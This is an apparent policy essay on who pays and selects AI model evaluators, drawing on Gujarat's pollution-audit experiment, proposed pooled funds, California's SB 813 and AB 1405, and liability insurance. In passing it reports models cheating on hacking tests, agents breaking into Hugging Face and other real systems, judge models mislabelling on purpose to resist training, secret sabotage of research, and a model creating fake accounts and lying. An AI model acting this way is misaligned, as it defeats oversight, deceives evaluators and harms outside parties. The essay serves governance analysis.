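A rival acting alone would have to consider retaliation. Suppose it would win $40 million in business by exposing the fault in the worked example, but the developer might respond by exposing a similar fault in the rival's own model, which would cost the rival $120 million. The rival would then gain on average only if the chance of retaliation were less than one in three.

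A rival also has less to gain from exposing a fault that its own models share. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when the UK's AISI ran hacking tests, every model tried to cheat on some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Anthropic might advertise its lower rate, but it would also be telling customers that its own model cheats.

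Developers do sometimes publish faults that their models share with competitors' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Anthropic researchers, describes several ways in which leading models misbehaved as agents. In one case, according to the monthly research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), models based on Anthropic's Claude that were judging other outputs knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86 percent of the time when the right one would have trained away behavior they endorsed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research it objected to. Publishing such results can improve a company's reputation for honesty, and a failure in a staged scenario is unlikely to delay a release.

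Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people think this is unlikely because the competition is so fierce. Competing companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, but also a reason to deny each other access.

### Security firms that publish what they find

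Security firms sell testing or protection, so publicizing an AI failure can help them advertise. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run for cheating. All but one of the models cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The models appeared to succeed 41.5 percent of the time, but they succeeded without cheating only 26.1 percent of the time. Anthropic had earlier reported near-perfect scores on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking tasks, without a check for cheating.

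On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, which had also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, began publishing results for the whole industry. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

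Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also draws on outside testers. In a November contest, more than 4,500 people attacked 26 models, and 1,179 of them got past a model's safeguards at least once.

The firm does have conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a significant share of it. OpenAI's models had the four lowest cheating rates in the tracker. There is no evidence that Kolter's position affected the results, but outsiders can't easily check, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One result suggests that the firm doesn't simply favor its partners. It developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, yet ranked an Nvidia model last at resisting hidden instructions. Attackers had a 94.3 percent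 chance of succeeding against that model within 15 attempts.

### Who noticed when models broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered real organizations' systems during hacking tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. METR (2026) found that on July 8 the agents set up a shared message board and started projects to find ways to cheat. The attack began on July 11 and wound down the next day. Evidently, nobody stopped the agents in the three days between. Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI let METR publish this account but removed some of the numbers to protect its intellectual property.

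Outside testers found two further cases, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. On July 25, AISI started a test in which agents were supposed to attack simulated networks, and it gave them internet access so they could download tools. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 events in which a model went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after detecting the problem. Semafor reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos created fake accounts to persuade a real software developer to accept malicious code, then lied about it.

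In the other case, Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI doesn't say when the test took place, so readers can't tell how long the break-in went unnoticed.

Both testers reported failures that were partly their own. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, and Irregular had set up its test incorrectly. This counts against the sixth premise, that each party follows its own interest. But the models had left traces on other people's systems, so staying silent would have been risky for the testers too.

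By mid-September, OpenAI had identified six more incidents and proposed a common, voluntary way for companies to report such incidents. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill."

### When alarming results pay

Some critics believe that evaluators are biased toward finding problems. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings attract attention from journalists and on social media. A headline about a model scheming against its users draws almost as much attention if the scheming occurs in 1 percent of tests as in 50 percent. Many evaluators also share donors with groups that campaign for mandatory evaluation. If alarming results help those campaigns succeed, the evaluators could get more work.

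In September 2026, Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe. The same evaluators also faced criticism for their ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

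A donor may both fear AI and own shares in an AI company, so it can be hard to tell which way a donation would push an evaluator. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees.

Developers may also welcome some alarming results. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was a leading model, points out that evidence a model can scheme or plan makes its developer look closer to building human-level AI. The developer can encourage such findings through the access it grants and the results it features in its system card.

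Still, evaluators don't always choose the alarming answer, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. A frightening result also doesn't necessarily threaten a release. OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating for hacking, and a frightening score that doesn't hold back the model still counts as a clean report. Donors, journalists and the developer can therefore gain from a report that a model is dangerously capable, but the developer still loses from a report that its safeguards don't work. Leicht adds that evaluators rarely recommend whether or how to release a model.

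### The claim that evaluations mainly serve the companies

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want people to stop funding evaluations. They argue that charities and taxpayers give AI companies free testing and good publicity, while the companies give up almost nothing in return. They also object that evaluation requires outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. In their view, evaluation also draws talented people away from campaigning for binding laws.

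The complaint about the burden of proof is strong, since no evaluator described so far could stop a release. But that power has to come from a law, and a legislature can write such a law more easily if working tests and people who can run them already exist. Free testing also helps people outside the company that developed the model. When AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI's updates presumably protected some of them. The campaigners would need to show that ending evaluation would lead to stricter laws, since ending it might just leave lawmakers with less evidence.

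### Which faults have a finder

The first premise is too broad. Outsiders can find many faults in a public model, and some outsiders profit from doing so. Their chance of success depends on where the evidence is and how often the fault appears.

| Fault | Likely finder | When |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior that users can trigger fairly often | Security firms, academics and sometimes rivals | Soon after release |
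| A break-in during a test | The tester or the victim, if either is monitoring | After the break-in begins |
| A rare failure in everyday use | A victim who can trace the harm to the model | After the harm |
| A weakness in training, internal monitoring or an unreleased model | Employees and evaluators with inside access | Possibly before release, but the public may not hear of it |

Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 runs. A tester who runs the model 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If customers run the model a million times a day, it will appear about 100 times daily, though they may not recognize it as a fault.

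The premise that no party gains from finding problems holds in a narrower form. Before a release, only the developer, its employees, and the evaluators and governments it gives access to can look for faults. The same is true after the release for faults whose evidence never leaves the company. Even someone willing to find these faults may be unable to warn the public about them. Transluce, for example, will have to leave OpenAI's internal-only models out of what it publishes.

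## Taking payment and selection away from the company being tested

Evaluators would depend less on the developer if someone else chose and paid them. The best evidence on whether this works comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly outside audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

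A factory could reportedly buy an audit report for as little as $200. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, but factories paid about $480 on average. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

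- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

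The researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules and found that many of the audits gave false results. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

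The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't explain the result.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in the wastewater, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was only slightly too high. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

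Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie doesn't mention the bonus for accuracy, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes only as part of what the researchers had tested.

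### Which part of the reform worked?

We can't tell from the experiment which parts of the reform mattered, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. There is weaker evidence for two parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and there was no such jump under the old rules. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old rules after a back-check at one of their clients, perhaps because they realized those factories could be back-checked too.

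The parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With back-checks but no assignment, a factory could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Assignment wouldn't help much either if the fee were too low to pay for honest work. The old system had certificates, a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client, and the threat of expulsion, but false reports were still routine. This suggests that licensing examiners does little good if companies still choose and pay their own.

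The earlier worked example shows why assignment may not be enough for AI. The evaluator would lose $20 million by reporting the fault and $5 million, its share of the harm, by keeping quiet. Suppose $16 million of that $20 million is future work for the developer. If someone else assigned the work, reporting would cost the evaluator only $4 million, so it would report. But the developer would still lose $45 million from a report, and it could offer the evaluator a favor, such as a consulting contract, to keep quiet.

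Suppose back-checks cover a fifth of all evaluations and always expose a hidden fault. The evaluator's silence is then worth $36 million to the developer on average. The evaluator would be sure to refuse a favor of that size only if being caught by a back-check would cost it more than $180 million. If back-checks cover half of evaluations, the required loss falls to $45 million. A small nonprofit may not have $180 million to lose, so an AI scheme might need more frequent back-checks than Gujarat's.

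### A levy that pays for inspecting auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public already have to pay a levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that Congress established through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board decides who may audit these companies, reviews parts of the auditors' work, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies face legal action if they don't pay the levy, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

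The levy under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 pays for the board that inspects auditors, not for the audits. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so any improvement in American audits since 2002 would be evidence for inspecting auditors, not for assigning them to companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the law.

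The board's inspections also differ from Gujarat's back-checks, in which engineering colleges went back to the factory and measured the pollution again. An inspector who reviews an auditor's files can see whether the auditor followed its procedures, but may miss a problem that isn't in the files.

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. After the financial crisis, Congress had considered assigning credit rating agencies to new securities, but regulators never adopted the idea. The evidence for assigning auditors therefore comes largely from one experiment with factories.

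### How a pooled fund for AI would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would combine a compulsory levy like the PCAOB's with assigned examiners. The examiners would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. The system would work roughly like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee is higher for companies whose models take more work to evaluate, for example because they are complex or change often.
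2. An oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what kind of work. An IVO that is good at assessing AI tutors wouldn't automatically qualify to test hacking skills.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for each job with a written plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
4. A separate fund administrator, overseen by a committee with fixed terms, picks the winner. It considers competence and security first and compares prices only among bidders that are good enough. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
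5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages, whatever the result.
6. The oversight body reviews a sample of finished evaluations, and a protected reserve pays for repeat tests when there are documented reasons for them.

The company can object to an IVO that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it can't choose the replacement. The companies and the IVOs have no role in governing the administrator. Neither the company nor the IVO that did the first test can block a repeat test.

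The plan in the third step would provide some of the protection that registration provides in clinical trials. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. If an evaluator has to make such choices before it sees the results, neither it nor the developer can later pick the more convenient number. The evaluator could still change the plan, but it would have to record and justify the change.

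The reserve is a weaker safeguard than Gujarat's back-checks because it pays for a repeat test only when something has aroused suspicion. An evaluator that hid a fault well might never face one. The oversight body would review some evaluations at random, but mostly by inspecting how the evaluator worked. Setting aside part of the reserve for random, unannounced repeat tests would bring the plan closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested.

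Kalkar and colleagues also reject paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which is sensible because such a bonus would reward false alarms. Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor could lose money by exaggerating or hiding pollution. An AI fund could copy this for tests on which two competent evaluators should get nearly the same result. Even then, earning the bonus would show only that the evaluator ran the test honestly, not that the test was the right one.

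Another way to check evaluators is to give them a problem whose answer the examiner already knows. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do to test their staff. For AI, the simulated case could be a model deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way. An evaluator that reported no problems with it would have to explain why.

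Some existing arrangements separate payment from selection without a pooled fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and choose the expert, and the firm must pay. Meta uses a trust that it can't revoke to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. The trust started with $130 million to cover six years, but the board depends on Meta to add more money. An AI company that disliked its evaluators could keep its promises to a voluntary trust and then let the money run out.

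A compulsory fee avoids that problem but may create others. The fees drug companies pay the FDA came with deadlines, and there is some disputed evidence that the agency made worse decisions when it hurried to meet them. AI companies would probably ask for deadlines too, because leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They work in AI evaluation, so their own field would gain from a guaranteed budget.

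### Who chooses the examiner under the new laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire an IVO.

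The second law, AB 1405, applies to audits of the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. An auditor may not examine its own work, but "reasonable compensation" from the audited company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Kalkar and colleagues summarize similar measures elsewhere:

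| Law or bill | Is an examination compulsory? | Who approves the examiners? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | No, it sets up a pilot program | Department of Consumer Protection, which can select up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | The law doesn't name anyone |
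| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

Their summary mentions no pooled fund or assignment of examiners in any of these measures. Illinois comes closest to separating auditors from developers' money, because it requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier developers. A strict reading would bar a developer from paying its auditor, so someone else would have to fund the audit, while a looser one would only stop the auditor from owning shares in the developer or relying on it for other income.

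California's rules resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. The state approves examiners, can remove dishonest ones and forbids payment for a particular result, but the company still picks and pays its examiner. AI evaluation may work better because there are few evaluators, each has a reputation to protect, and some refuse payment from developers. Duflo and colleagues think that having few auditors in a market gives each auditor better reasons to be accurate, but add that this hasn't been enough in the United States without a regulator.

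Some of the measures would also make a lenient examiner more valuable. An early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certificate for its model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A developer would then have wanted the certificate even if nobody trusted it, much as banks wanted AAA ratings to satisfy their regulators. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. Connecticut's pilot also gives verified companies some support in court.

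The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This might persuade more organizations to become evaluators, but it would also reduce an evaluator's loss from missing a fault, which was only $5 million in the worked example.

Anthropic has also proposed a framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), that would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's full risk report, have access to its most capable models, and generally be free to publish its criticisms. These are much stronger rights than most evaluators have now. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, so an evaluator that wanted to be chosen again would have a reason to please it.

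### Too few evaluators to assign at random

Random assignment needs a large pool of examiners. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked for the factories in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Frontier AI has only a few specialized private evaluators, and they often study different risks. If only one of them can test for biological weapons risks, random assignment is impossible for that test.

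A fund could still help if there is only one qualified evaluator. The developer can't shop around in that case, but it can decide whether to invite the evaluator back. Under a fund, the evaluator's next job would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. Taking the choice away from the developer therefore matters more than making it random.

The pool of evaluators could also grow. More auditors applied to join the Gujarat experiment than it needed, probably because the pay and conditions were better than usual. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund for training and for grants to new evaluators. But AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more, so growing the pool may take years.

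Stricter rules on independence would make the shortage worse. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had an important role at the company in the work being audited. The bill also forbids people to discuss a job with a company they are auditing, as one METR evaluator did with Anthropic in 2026. An earlier version would have barred people who worked on an audit from joining the company for a year afterward, but legislators dropped that rule. Without it, companies and auditors have more people to hire from, but someone working on an audit can hope for a job offer from the company as soon as the audit ends.

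The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Kalkar and colleagues agree that neither the standards nor the institutions to certify evaluators exist yet, but they would introduce the requirements in stages as methods improve. The Chamber's objection does apply to back-checks, because Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor only when everyone had to measure the same pollutants in the same way. A fund for AI could start with the tests that different evaluators can already repeat reliably and add matters of judgment later.

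### What an assigned evaluator might not see

Developers now show outsiders unreleased models and internal records partly because they trust the people they invited. A developer that had to accept an evaluator it didn't choose might share as little as possible. Credit ratings somewhat support this worry, since issuers may have told more to the agencies they hired.

A government can run into the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not supply all of it on time, which delayed later audits.

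Under the proposal, the evaluator lists the evidence it needs in advance, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision if the company objects. If the evidence still doesn't arrive, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. A company therefore couldn't get a clean report by withholding its records. This works only if customers and regulators treat "insufficient evidence" as bad news. If they ignore it, a company with something to hide may prefer that finding to a full examination.

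An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question, and a new team would have had to repeat some of that work. In Gujarat, an auditor needed only about a day per visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn. The administrator could assign an AI evaluator to a developer for a term of, say, three years that the developer could not shorten or extend. The evaluator would keep its expertise without having to compete for renewal, although it might still become too friendly with the company's staff.

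Security is also a reasonable concern, because each additional evaluator is another way for a model or trade secret to leak. The oversight body could vet evaluators' staff and computer systems, and revoke the designation of any evaluator that mishandled confidential material. Developers would probably still prefer to do the vetting themselves, as OpenAI does for the Transluce team.

### A licensing body that prefers clean reports

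The body that licenses evaluators may have its own reasons to avoid bad news. It could belong to a government that wants the AI industry to grow, or worry that a series of alarming reports would lead to political attacks on its budget. In California, the working groups that help write the criteria for IVOs must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the technology, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

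Separating licensing from assignment limits the damage. A body with both powers could punish a harsh evaluator without revoking its license, by never giving it work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the fund to have a separately governed administrator, which would assign the work but not see the findings.

The separation is still incomplete, because the administrator would operate under the oversight body and choose evaluators partly by the grades that body had given their earlier work. An oversight body that disliked bad news could give a harsh evaluator poor grades, and the administrator would then send it fewer jobs without knowing the real reason. Drawing lots among all qualified evaluators would reduce this risk, but would sometimes pass over the one with the most relevant experience. An insurer that had to pay for missed faults might judge evaluators better than either body.

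Whoever repeats the tests also needs to be independent of the first evaluator. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking. There are so few AI evaluators that two might regularly check each other's work, which would give each a reason to be lenient. Universities or government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do some of the repeat tests, if they took no other work from the fund.

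Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted accurate reports. It considered the old audits useless, helped design the experiment, and had already shut off power and water to serious polluters. New York City's consumer department, by contrast, missed most of the potential violations that the state comptroller's staff found in the same audits of hiring software. The federal government's agreements with AI developers are voluntary, so an assigned evaluator could truthfully report a serious fault and the developer could still release the model on schedule.

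## Making a missed fault costly and a found fault rewarding

An evaluator that is independent of the developer may still search carelessly if it loses little by missing a fault. In the worked example, the evaluator bore only $5 million of the $500 million in harm. Lawmakers could make evaluators pay more for faults they miss, or pay them for good detection, regardless of who hires them.

### Letting an insurer do the checking

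The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that AI developers should have to carry liability insurance, which pays people the developer harms. The argument has five main premises:

1. An IVO that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.
2. A government can police lenient IVOs only if it has the expertise to second-guess them, and it turned to IVOs because it lacked that expertise.
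3. Customers won't insist on strict testing, because much of the harm falls on other people.
4. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays for the mistake in claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client. It therefore wants an accurate assessment, and keeps watching for as long as the policy runs.
5. Developers won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because they can't lose more than they own.

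If these conditions hold, the government only has to set minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay. It doesn't have to judge which models are safe. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an outside evaluator.

The fifth premise describes a company that is "judgment-proof," meaning it can't pay what a court might order. Suppose the $500 million in the worked example is a one-in-ten chance of $5 billion in damage, and courts would hold the developer liable for all of it. If the developer has only $1 billion, it expects to lose $100 million. Reporting the fault would cost it $120 million, so it keeps quiet. If the law requires it to carry insurance that pays up to $3 billion, the insurer expects to lose $300 million from the fault. An insurer that sees a 20 percent chance of such a fault would spend up to $60 million looking for it, provided the policy lets it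 require a repair. The largest developers could pay far more than $1 billion, so the problem arises for them only with larger disasters.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned and needed honest advice about electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. Car insurers similarly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

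The fire insurers paid whenever an insured building burned, but an AI liability insurer pays only if a victim can show that the developer was responsible. The liability insurer therefore saves money when the developer repairs a fault, but also when nobody traces the damage to the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites critics who found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Compulsory insurance would therefore give insurers a reason to have faults found and repaired, but little reason to publish them.

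Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Insurers have sometimes charged too little for a risk to win customers. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate, whereas Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer that covers a few major developers against catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards and have developers review each other's incidents. The developers would pay for each other's disasters, so each would gain from finding a rival's fault. But as owners, they might also agree to keep the standards easy.

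### Disasters too large to insure

An insurer has little financial reason to look for a fault when most of the damage would exceed the policy's limit. Suppose the $500 million in expected harm now comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of $500 billion in damage. The policy still pays at most $3 billion, so the insurer expects to lose only $3 million, even less than the evaluator's original $5 million. Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and therefore proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. Weil's other proposals include government oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

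One option is to require all frontier developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. In American nuclear power, for example, an accident at one reactor can lead to charges for every other licensed reactor. Sharing the cost among AI developers would make more money available to pay a court's judgment and give rivals another reason to look for each other's faults.

The second is for the government to cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, where total payouts are capped at $100 billion a year. This would help victims but wouldn't make developers more careful. Trout lists the hope of a government bailout among the things that make companies careless.

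A third option is to let courts impose punitive damages for near misses. If one near miss in 100 turns into a $500 billion disaster, a court would have to charge about $5 billion for each near miss to make the developer take the full risk into account. This would punish dangerous behavior before the disaster, while the company can still pay. However, courts would have very little evidence for estimating the one-in-100 figure. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which AI companies now report largely out of goodwill.

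Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it seems less plausible for safeguards against biological weapons, which might never prevent an ordinary insurance claim.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

Insurers have mostly been trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026, standard wording became available for American insurers to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as those caused by advertising (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use this wording or their own equivalent. A review of state filings found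 2,369 such exclusions in force by the middle of the year, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They could make customers more interested in faults, because a company that can't insure against a bad model has more to lose from buying one.

Some specialists do sell AI coverage. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, which is close to what Weil has in mind. But Allen found that such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s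 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

OpenAI has discussed setting up a "captive," an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive would satisfy a carelessly written insurance law without giving any outsider a reason to look for faults, and Trout would forbid developers from relying on one.

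Allen gives two reasons for the insurers' caution. A flaw in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, but insurance normally depends on most clients not having a disaster in the same year. Insurers also can't check how their clients use AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. They could also sell one-year policies and reassess the risk whenever a developer starts a major training run.

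Weil thinks the system is working as intended if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the insurance premium. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse to cover any frontier developer because they don't understand the risk, mandatory insurance becomes a ban on careful and careless developers alike.

### Suing the evaluator

The law could instead make evaluators pay for faults they miss. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example owed victims a tenth of the outside harm, or $39 million. Staying silent would then cost it $44 million, compared with $20 million for reporting, so it would report any fault it found.

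Under strict liability, the evaluator would also owe $39 million for a fault that it missed despite doing everything right. If the fault has a 20 percent chance of existing and a careful evaluator finds it three times out of four, the evaluator has a 5 percent chance of owing the money, at an average cost of almost $2 million. It would have to turn down any job that earned less, or charge every developer more, including those with safe models. In *AI Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher (2026) warns that such fees can drive away honest clients, because an examiner that can't tell them from dishonest ones charges both the same.

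Strict liability has advantages. Victims aren't part of the contract between evaluator and developer, so the contract can't waive the victims' claims. Courts also don't have to decide how careful an evaluator should have been. But Langenbucher thinks it would suit AI badly, since the standards are still vague and evaluators often see only part of a system. An evaluator afraid of liability might demand excessive precautions, or fill its report with so many reservations that nobody could use it.

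The alternative is to make evaluators pay only if they were negligent. A scandal over breast implants shows how unpredictable this can be. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with industrial silicone, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's compliance with European rules. Victims argued that TÜV would have exposed the fraud if it had made surprise inspections or checked PIP's invoices, as it should have. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that European law imposed no general duty to do either, and left compensation to national courts. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU has since made surprise inspections compulsory.

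That rule may do more for patients than the lawsuits did, because examiners now know what they have to do. Liability for AI evaluators would likewise work best for well-defined tests where the evaluator had full access. The evaluator would also need enough money or insurance to pay, since a small nonprofit can be as unable to pay damages as a developer. Europe's AI Act requires the bodies that certify AI systems to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this probably covers claims from developers but not from victims. The federal draft takes the opposite approach and would protect IVOs from most lawsuits.

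### Why paying for each catch can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how rewarding evaluators for every fault they find can fail. In the model, every AI company must have an auditor, and thorough auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing. The government can't tell which it is getting, but the companies can, and many of them behave safely only when the auditor is thorough.

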